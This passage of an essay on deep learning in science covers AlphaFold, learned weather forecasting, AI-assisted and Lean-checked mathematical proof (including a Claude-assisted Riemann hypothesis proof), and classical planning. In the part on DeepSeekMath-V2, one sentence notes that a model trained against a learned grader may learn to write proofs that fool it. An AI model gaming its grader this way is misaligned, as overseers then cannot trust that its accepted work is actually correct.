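Fragment assembly builds a predicted structure from pieces of known ones instead of simulating how the protein folds. The best-known program, Rosetta, came from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. For each short stretch of the chain, it looks up the shapes that similar sequences take in known structures. It then swaps these shapes in and out at random and mostly keeps the swaps that improve an energy score, which combines physics with statistics from known proteins. If a chain has 20 stretches with ten candidate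 shapes each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, so the method worked best on small proteins.

Since 1994, researchers have compared their methods for predicting protein structures in a blind test called CASP. They receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and difficult proteins remained intractable.

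*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a score of 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group. The score adds up how far a group's predictions were above average. In 2020, at CASP14, the redesigned AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and Baker's group came second with 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

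By CASP14, the leading rivals also used neural networks. Typically a network predicted the distances between residues, and a separate program turned them into a structure. CASP14 therefore compared a network that handled nearly all of the prediction with systems that used a network for part of it, more than it compared deep learning with physics.

### What AlphaFold 2 builds in

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. If two touching residues have opposite charges and a mutation reverses one, the protein may survive only if the other reverses too. Among 100 related proteins, the two positions might then have opposite charges in 95, compared with about 50 by chance. This pattern suggests that the residues are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

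The program uses this information in five steps:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table. It also looks for known structures of related proteins.
2. A network called the Evoformer processes this table together with a second one, which describes every pair of residues. Each of its 48 blocks uses each table to update the other.
3. Within each block, the Evoformer updates a pair by looking at triangles. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart.
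4. A structure module places each residue in space as a small rigid object that it can move and turn. Its design ensures that rotating the whole protein does not change the predicted shape.
5. The program feeds the result back through the network three times to refine it.

AlphaFold's designers built in the triangle updates and the treatment of rotation, but they did not include a rule for which residues attract each other. Jumper and colleagues note that AlphaFold places hydrogen bonds correctly without a scoring function for them.

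Their ablations showed that many parts contributed to the accuracy. The Evoformer has two mechanisms for updating triangles, and a network with only one was still highly accurate, though less so than with both. The team also removed two large collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely residues match their true positions, the score fell by 0.4 points without one collection, 0.7 without the other, and 6.1 without both. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

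Explicit physics contributed least. After the network predicts a structure, a conventional model of atomic forces adjusts it. Jumper and colleagues found that this adjustment removes impossible bond lengths and similar flaws but does not make the prediction more accurate.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, has less built-in knowledge and predicts the structures of more kinds of molecule, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* describes how a simpler module, the Pairformer, replaced the Evoformer. A diffusion model, which starts from a random cloud of atoms, replaced the structure module. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, also dropped the special treatment of rotation and trained the network on randomly rotated examples instead. Rotated characters similarly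 helped AttentiveMatcher catch up with BPL. AlphaFold 3 still uses the triangles and the related sequences, so some built-in knowledge remains.

### What changed in biology

Before AlphaFold, laboratory structures covered 17 percent of the residues in human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) provided confident predictions for 58 percent. The public AlphaFold database now contains more than 214 million predicted structures. Predicting the structure of a medium-sized protein takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Laboratories use the predictions to interpret their own X-ray and electron microscope data.

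In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, whom the committee honoured for protein design. Rothman (2023) wrote in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold had already accelerated many areas of chemistry, biology and medicine. That is an expert's judgement in an essay celebrating an award. Protein structures are much easier to count than discoveries or medicines that would not otherwise exist, and a new drug still has to go through years of trials.

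AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of laboratory results. Many proteins work by changing shape, and a single prediction does not show the other shapes or how often the protein takes them, so physical simulation is still useful for studying such movement. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is weaker on parts of a protein that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. Jumper and colleagues report that it does well on new folds (overall shapes absent from its training data), so a shortage of related sequences seems to be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar shape.

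### Two ways to forecast the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell changes. Suppose wind of speed u blows into a cell of width Δx. Over a time step Δt, the temperature T of the cell changes to

T + (u Δt / Δx) (T_upwind − T)

In a five-minute step, a wind of 10 metres a second replaces 30 percent of the air in a cell 10 kilometres wide. If the air upwind is 2 degrees warmer, the cell warms by 0.6 degrees. A real model solves many such equations in three dimensions, and would need 2,880 five-minute steps for a ten-day forecast. It also needs approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell.

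DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts the weather with a neural network that contains no equations of motion. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. During training, gradient descent reduced the squared difference between the network's predictions and past weather.

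Deep learning forecasts are usually compared with those of HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *GraphCast* (2022) reports that its network had a lower root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) than HRES on 90 percent of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, altitude and time ahead. The network produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

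A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39, even though the temperature will not be 39. Such forecasts have low average error but understate extremes.

GenCast, DeepMind's next system, instead uses a diffusion model to generate many different possible forecasts, known as an ensemble. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

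CRPS = average |xᵢ − y| − ½ average |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here y is the observed value, and the xᵢ are the ensemble's forecasts. The second average runs over all pairs, including each forecast paired with itself. If the forecasts are 38 and 42 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 41, both averages are 2, so the score is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. Lower scores are better, and a single forecast of 38 would score 3. The score therefore rewards an ensemble for having a spread that reflects the actual uncertainty, as well as for being close to the observed value.

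Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, a Korean overview of published results, reports that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 targets and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. Both figures come from GenCast's developer. ECMWF began running a learned model, AIFS, in its regular service in 2025, and announced that it improved on the physics model by up to 20 percent, including for tropical cyclone tracks.

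Researchers outside Google have since tested forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*). Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25 percent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and the operational version of GenCast had one 17 percent lower. But a simple statistical correction lowered the ensemble's own CRPS by 14 percent. A weather service could therefore get more than half of WeatherNext 2's advantage by correcting the physics model's habitual errors.

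The saving in computation is easier to establish. According to Lee, a learned model that the US weather agency NOAA introduced in December 2025 makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 percent of the computing resources that NOAA's physics model needs. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that WeatherNext can give an extra day's warning of cyclones. If that holds up in use, it could save many lives, but it would improve an existing service rather than bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

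### Record-breaking weather

Learned models would be expected to fail most on record-breaking extremes, because their training data contain no examples of records set later. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) argued that they do fail there, in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), identified places and times in 2020 when the weather broke the local 1979–2017 record for that month. It counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

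HRES had smaller errors on these records than GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather or Fudan University's FuXi at nearly every lead time, even though the learned models mostly did better on ordinary weather. The learned models' errors also grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compared this to "an implicit ceiling" set by the training data.

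The main objection is that looking only at records that occurred ignores false alarms. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one. Zhang himself co-wrote a paper that examines this problem, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* It gives these results for heat records in 2022, including those for Microsoft's Aurora:

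| Model | Share of actual records missed | Share of predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES did better than the learned models when the researchers scored only records that actually occurred. The learned models generally did better at longer lead times on a score that counted false alarms, but that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues concluded that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted them. Which model is better then depends on how much false alarms and misses each harm the user. A hospital, for example, usually loses less by preparing for a heatwave that never comes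 than by getting no warning of one that does.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also comparing the models on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. However, all the learned models in their study gave single forecasts, and a model trained to predict an average will understate records even if it handles unfamiliar weather well.

Comparing ensembles is a fairer test. Wessel and colleagues found that between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. They also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's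 score was 24 percent lower than ECMWF's. The improvement was 10 percent when the forecasts were checked against weather stations, which is probably the safer figure because it doesn't depend on a reconstruction of the weather.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's. All four did better on heat and cold records, but results for wind were mixed. About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred, so the gain was mostly from fewer false alarms. Rankings could also reverse when the researchers changed the dataset they treated as the truth. The evidence no longer supports a general limit on what learned models can forecast, but it does not show that they are better at every kind of extreme. Both ensemble studies cover a single year, and neither tested extreme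 rain.

### A hybrid, and the problem of a changing climate

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval et al., 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which combines the two approaches. A conventional solver calculates large-scale air movement. For each column of the atmosphere, a neural network then estimates the effects of clouds and other small processes, which conventional models approximate with hand-written formulas. The researchers wrote the solver so that gradients can pass through it. During training, they can therefore compare a forecast several days ahead with the actual weather and adjust the network according to its effect on the whole forecast.

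Kochkov and colleagues reported that NeuralGCM's accuracy was competitive with that of learned models and ECMWF's ensemble, and that its simulations stayed realistic over decades. Purely learned ensembles now forecast well without a solver, so NeuralGCM's success does not show that good short-term forecasts need one. NeuralGCM's published forecasts are coarse and do not include temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

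Physics matters more for questions about a different climate. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin Schmidt, 2026) describes a project that tested learned models by making the oceans uniformly warmer. The models' responses varied widely and were mostly unreliable. One reason is that tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network can score well by learning that conditions persist. When the ocean suddenly warms, a physics model heats the air above it, while the network may predict that the air stays as it was. None of these learned models can yet calculate how much a given rise in carbon dioxide would warm the planet.

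Schmidt reports that hybrids remain mostly experimental in climate science. Their neural components sometimes produce nonsense and are hard to connect to old models written in Fortran. AI agents may make connecting them easier, since researchers recently used agents to translate a complete ocean model into a language that supports gradients. If so, deep learning would improve the physics models rather than replace them.

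### Where the training data came from

GraphCast and most competing models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Observations leave large gaps, especially over oceans and high in the atmosphere, so ECMWF combines them with short forecasts from its physics model. The method is a form of Bayesian inference, with the forecast as the prior. If the model gives 20 degrees with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer gives 23 with a typical error of 1, the thermometer gets four times the weight and the best estimate is 22.4.

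Most learned models also need such an estimate of current conditions to start each forecast. The low running costs of GraphCast and GenCast therefore exclude the cost of the physics model and observing network that supply their inputs. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now appearing, so learned models may come to depend less on these estimates.

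AlphaFold 2 depended on laboratory work in a similar way. It trained on structures that experimenters had released by April 2018. Its designers added to these by having an early version predict about 350,000 more and training a new network partly on the most confident predictions. Meteorologists and structural biologists had both spent decades building large, public and fairly consistent archives before deep learning arrived. A science without such an archive would first have to collect the data or write a simulator good enough to generate them.

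## Mathematical proof

A computer can check a fully written-out proof by rule, so mathematics doesn't need an archive of measurements like those used to train AlphaFold and GraphCast. Symbolic programs have also searched for proofs since the 1950s. In the systems that now produce new results, a neural network usually finds the argument and a symbolic program checks it. Before the check, the argument is formalised, which means it is rewritten in a language that a computer can check.

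### Proof by search alone

In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is

¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Ordinary logic clearly satisfies all three. The hard part was to show that nothing essentially different does, and mathematicians failed to settle it for more than 60 years. EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof in October 1996.

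EQP derived new equations by replacing equals with equals. Given x + 0 = x and x + (−x) = 0, such a program can set x to 0 in the second equation, which gives 0 + (−0) = 0. The first equation simplifies the left side to −0, so −0 = 0. The program stores this equation, discards any that are too long or redundant, and continues until it reaches its goal. The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory, and the proof was short enough for people to follow. It relied on earlier work by Steve Winker, who had found simpler conditions that would settle the question. EQP proved that one of them always holds.

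In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers in a much larger search to answer a question from the mathematician Ronald Graham. He had asked whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. They showed that we can do this for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, but chains of forced choices rule out enormous groups of them at once. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13².

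The team split the problem into about a million cases and solved them in two days on 800 processor cores. The full proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. Nobody can read a proof of that size, and it gives no hint of why the limit is 7,825. The method also works only on finite problems. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so someone must first find a finite problem that settles them all.

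### AlphaGeometry and its rivals

Solving a geometry problem often requires adding a point or line that the question does not mention. A program can work out everything that follows from a given diagram, but there are infinitely many ways to add new points. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, used a language model to choose what to add. For example, the program might have to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, without already having this theorem among its rules.

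1. A person writes the problem in a formal language.
2. A symbolic engine applies its rules of geometry, and some algebra for angles and lengths, until it finds nothing new. It has not reached the goal.
3. The language model proposes a construction. Here it adds D, the midpoint of BC.
4. The engine starts again. It now has BD = DC and AB = AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.
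5. If the engine stalls again, the model proposes another construction.

The model learned without any human proofs, from data produced using the same symbolic engine it works with to prove theorems. DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Whenever a proof used a point that the theorem did not mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million training examples, about 9 million of them with added constructions.

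DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. It solved 25, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. Without the language model, the symbolic engine solved 14. Hand-written rules for adding points to the diagram raised that to 18, seven fewer than with the language model.

Even that comparison overrated the network. In 1978 the mathematician Wu Wenjun published a method that turns geometry problems into polynomial equations. If B is at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y), then AB = AC simplifies to 4x = 0. The claim that the line from A to the midpoint of BC is perpendicular to BC becomes 2x = 0, which follows at once. For harder problems, Wu's method divides the polynomial for the conclusion by those for the assumptions and checks whether the remainder is zero.

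DeepMind had credited Wu's method with solving 10 problems, but later in 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues found that it solved 15. They also found that it solved 21 when combined with the kind of symbolic deduction AlphaGeometry uses, on a laptop with five minutes per problem. In 2025 Boyan Duan and colleagues reported HAGeo, a program that used hand-written heuristics to choose which points to add.

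| System | Problems solved, out of 30 | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | 14 | no |
| Wu's method alone | 15 | no |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 | no |
| Wu's method with symbolic deduction | 21 | no |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | yes |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 | yes |
| HAGeo | 28 | no |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | yes |

The developers of the later systems knew which problems had defeated AlphaGeometry, and a gap of two or three problems out of 30 means little. But the results do show that Olympiad geometry doesn't require a language model. AlphaGeometry 2, which DeepMind described in 2025, solved 42 of the 50 Olympiad geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024, slightly more than the average gold medallist. Its engine alone solved 16, so it depended heavily on its language model. Neither Wu's method nor any of these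 engines can help with a problem about prime numbers.

### Training against a proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which people can write almost any mathematics. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone applies that function to a proof of C, Lean rejects the step, just as a compiler rejects a program that tries to divide a number by a word. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a large program called the elaborator translates what people or models write into a minimal logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation step by step. Only the kernel has to be correct for the result to be trustworthy.

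DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs much as AlphaZero learned chess. Its network started by reading code and mathematical text, and then studied about 300,000 proof steps that people had written. The main training worked like this:

1. Another language model translated about a million problems into Lean, in many versions each, for a total of some 80 million statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because a wrong version of a problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.
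2. For each statement, the network suggested steps, and Lean carried them out and returned what remained to be proved. To show that n² + n is even, AlphaProof might split the problem into even n and odd n. It would then have to complete both branches, whereas a Go program needs only one good move.
3. When Lean accepted a proof or a disproof, gradient descent made its steps more probable in future and improved the network's estimate of how much work a position still needed.

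For a hard problem, AlphaProof also generated a large number of variations on it and trained on those before trying again.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of more than 600 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on this result in November 2025, according to the Lean project's timeline. Unlike the contestants, the systems had people translate the problems into formal language for them, and some of their solutions took up to three days instead of hours.

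A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the contest's time limit. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Neither model used Lean during the test, so formal proof was no longer necessary at this level, where an expert can check a solution in a few minutes. It was not a disadvantage either, since Harmonic's Aristotle, which does use Lean, also solved five problems.

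These results do not show the effect of removing the checker alone, because the 2025 models also differed in size, training and computation. They may have learned from checkers during training.

### From years of formalisation to days

Formalisation used to be the slowest part of the work. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years checking the proof and said they were 99 percent sure of it. Hales then organised a formal proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that its 500,000 lines took about 20 years of human work.

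In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Hales, it wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been formalising a newer proof by hand. A post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), explains that the model followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. People had discovered the proof, a neural network formalised it, and a symbolic program checked it.

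Formalized mathematics is close to what Lenat wanted from Cyc. Like Cyc, Lean's shared library, Mathlib, was written by hand in a logical language. It has nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Unlike Cyc, it is open to everyone, and a machine checks every proof in it. AI systems now read mathematical texts and write formal versions themselves, a stage that Cyc never reached. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that one company's agents turned 7,654 pages of algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean.

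In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Lean checks that proofs follow from definitions, but it cannot check whether a definition means what mathematicians intended.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Some came with Lean code, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains why that is not enough to make a paper's main claim certain. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If a programmer formalizing it writes "natural numbers" instead, Lean includes zero, and the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could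 prove it.

A reader who knows Lean can spot that mistake in two lines, but for more advanced subjects the definitions alone can take thousands of lines. Another company, Axiom, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

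The same post puts the share of OpenAI papers with Lean code at "around 45%" and their number at 290, which would be 40 percent. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean catches.

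### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s is a complex number and a standard technique extends the function to values for which the sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on a single vertical line, called the critical line.

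The position of the zeros determines how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that for every x above 2,657, the estimate for the number of primes up to x is off by at most √x ln x / (8π). At a million that limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

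Claude had already contributed to a weaker result. Ye (2026) reports in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* that Alpöge and Furman used Claude in August to prove that slightly more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. Ye then found another proof based on older papers and asked whether mathematicians could have combined them 26 years before Claude. The August result may therefore have been within reach of existing ideas. It also left the Riemann hypothesis open, since a single zero off the line would refute it.

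The November proof starts from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the problem. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each zero as often as it repeats. So if we can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 that has a tenfold zero at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most 100 solutions. Taking derivatives shows how often a zero repeats, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

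Alpöge's note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a substitute that uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Alpöge writes that he chose the two ideas to combine and the setting for combining them. Claude then suggested using √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, or 100 lifts when X is 10,000. He counts this among tens of such contributions and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

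That division of credit rests on Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, suspects that Alpöge's results reflect both skill in directing AI and access to better models and more computation. How much each mattered affects whether others could do the same with a public model.

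**Formalisation.** Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a conventional paper. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) dates the whole project from 6 October to 16 November, so Claude must have written nearly all of the code. Alpöge at first said a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. He later called it a joke, and Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

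**Checking.** The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, with the endorsement of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative. Their statement goes through four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where specialists had vetted it, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before. Alpöge and Claude therefore had no chance to define the problem in their own favour.
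2. The code compiles. Dozens of people got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

The fourth test needed several checkers because Lean had a soundness bug, discovered that summer, that could have let it accept a false proof. A bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is consistent.

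The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised version, which makes the same prediction for a wider family of functions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking all five theorems in the release himself, including the generalised ones. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results they depend on and found no errors. An undetected mistake is still conceivable but much less likely than in an ordinary journal article.

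### What people have understood so far

A valid proof may explain very little. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The same objection could be made to Heule's 200-terabyte proof. Unlike Heule's proof, the Riemann proof contains general ideas that people can extract, and they began to do so within days.

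On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all of them accepted it. Automatic checking makes such large cuts safe because anyone can confirm that the shorter version proves the same statements.

Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from Claude and other models. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove, and takes some inputs from the Lean code. MeteoWeb reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the central mechanism. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had yet published a complete readable account and the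 Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

### How much depends on the checker

Lean is a convenience for some mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using an AI model to formalise his own papers. He could check them by hand, but he finds mistakes sooner and more reliably by formalising them.

AlphaProof got its training signal from the proof checker Lean, much as a Go program gets its signal from the final score. Without Lean, it could not have distinguished good proofs from bad ones. However, a training signal does not have to be symbolic. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one language model to grade ordinary written proofs and used the grades to train another, which then reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. But a model trained this way may learn to write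 proofs that fool the grader.

Mathematicians could not have accepted Alpöge's proof in its original form without the checker. Nobody could have refereed 17 million lines, and few mathematicians would have believed a claim of this size from an author who did not fully understand it. Whether Claude needed Lean to find the argument is less clear, because nobody appears to have published an attempt without it. Checking should matter more as arguments get longer. If each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-step proof is sound 99 percent of the time, but a thousand-step proof is sound only 37 percent of the time. People also write long proofs without formal checkers, but they spend months rechecking them, and referees still find gaps.

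The proof supports the modest claim that deep learning can be the main part of a system with explicit parts. The explicit part was indispensable for checking the proof and perhaps for training the network, but the decisive ideas came from a person and a neural network, so it was not the explicit core that Belle and Marcus ask for. EQP and the SAT solvers, which do have such a core, remain excellent at problems that people have already put into the right form.

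International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the result has no immediate applications and would not change how encryption works. Within mathematics, the result turns many theorems that depended on the hypothesis into unconditional ones. More important for Karnofsky's definition, an AI system did a large share of the work on a problem that had defeated leading mathematicians since 1859.

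Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a comment that thezvi reproduces that the same methods should make AI very good at anything we can definitely test. Mathematical proofs fit that description, since Lean can check a million attempts for the cost of the electricity and hardware. Software fits it fairly well, because developers can run tests and compilers in seconds. New drugs and batteries fit it less well. A drug company, for example, has to wait years to learn whether one treatment works.

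## Planning and logic puzzles

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Symbolic programs called classical planners search for such sequences, and LLMs can attempt the same problems by writing out the steps. A simple program can check whether a plan works, so planning allows the most direct comparison between LLMs and symbolic AI.

### How a planner stacks three blocks

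Suppose block C is on top of block A, and block B stands by itself on the table. We want a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner needs a description with three parts:

- **Initial state:** C is on A, A and B are on the table, and nothing is on B or C.
- **Actions:** a block with nothing on it can move to the table, or onto another block with nothing on it.
- **Goal:** A is on B, and B is on C.

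*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a valid plan in the usual way, as one in which every action is allowed in the state where it occurs and the last state satisfies the goal. Most planners read problems in a standard language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

A common search method adds the number of moves made so far to a heuristic, an estimate of how many moves remain, and always continues from the state with the lowest total. A simple heuristic is the number of goal facts that are still false. It never overestimates, because each move changes the position of only one block and so can make at most one of the two goal facts true.

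1. Three moves are possible at the start. Putting B on C gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Moving C to the table or onto B gives 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The planner tries B on C. This is a dead end, because A is now at the bottom of the tower and the only possible move is to take B off again.
3. The planner returns to the start and moves C to the table. From there, putting B on C gives 2 + 1 = 3. (Putting A on B gives the same total but does not lead to a three-move solution.)
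4. Putting A on B completes the tower, with a total of 3 + 0 = 3.

No unexplored state has a total below 3, so this plan is as short as possible. With enough time and memory, the planner always finds a shortest plan if one exists. If none exists, it eventually runs out of states to try, which proves that the problem is impossible.

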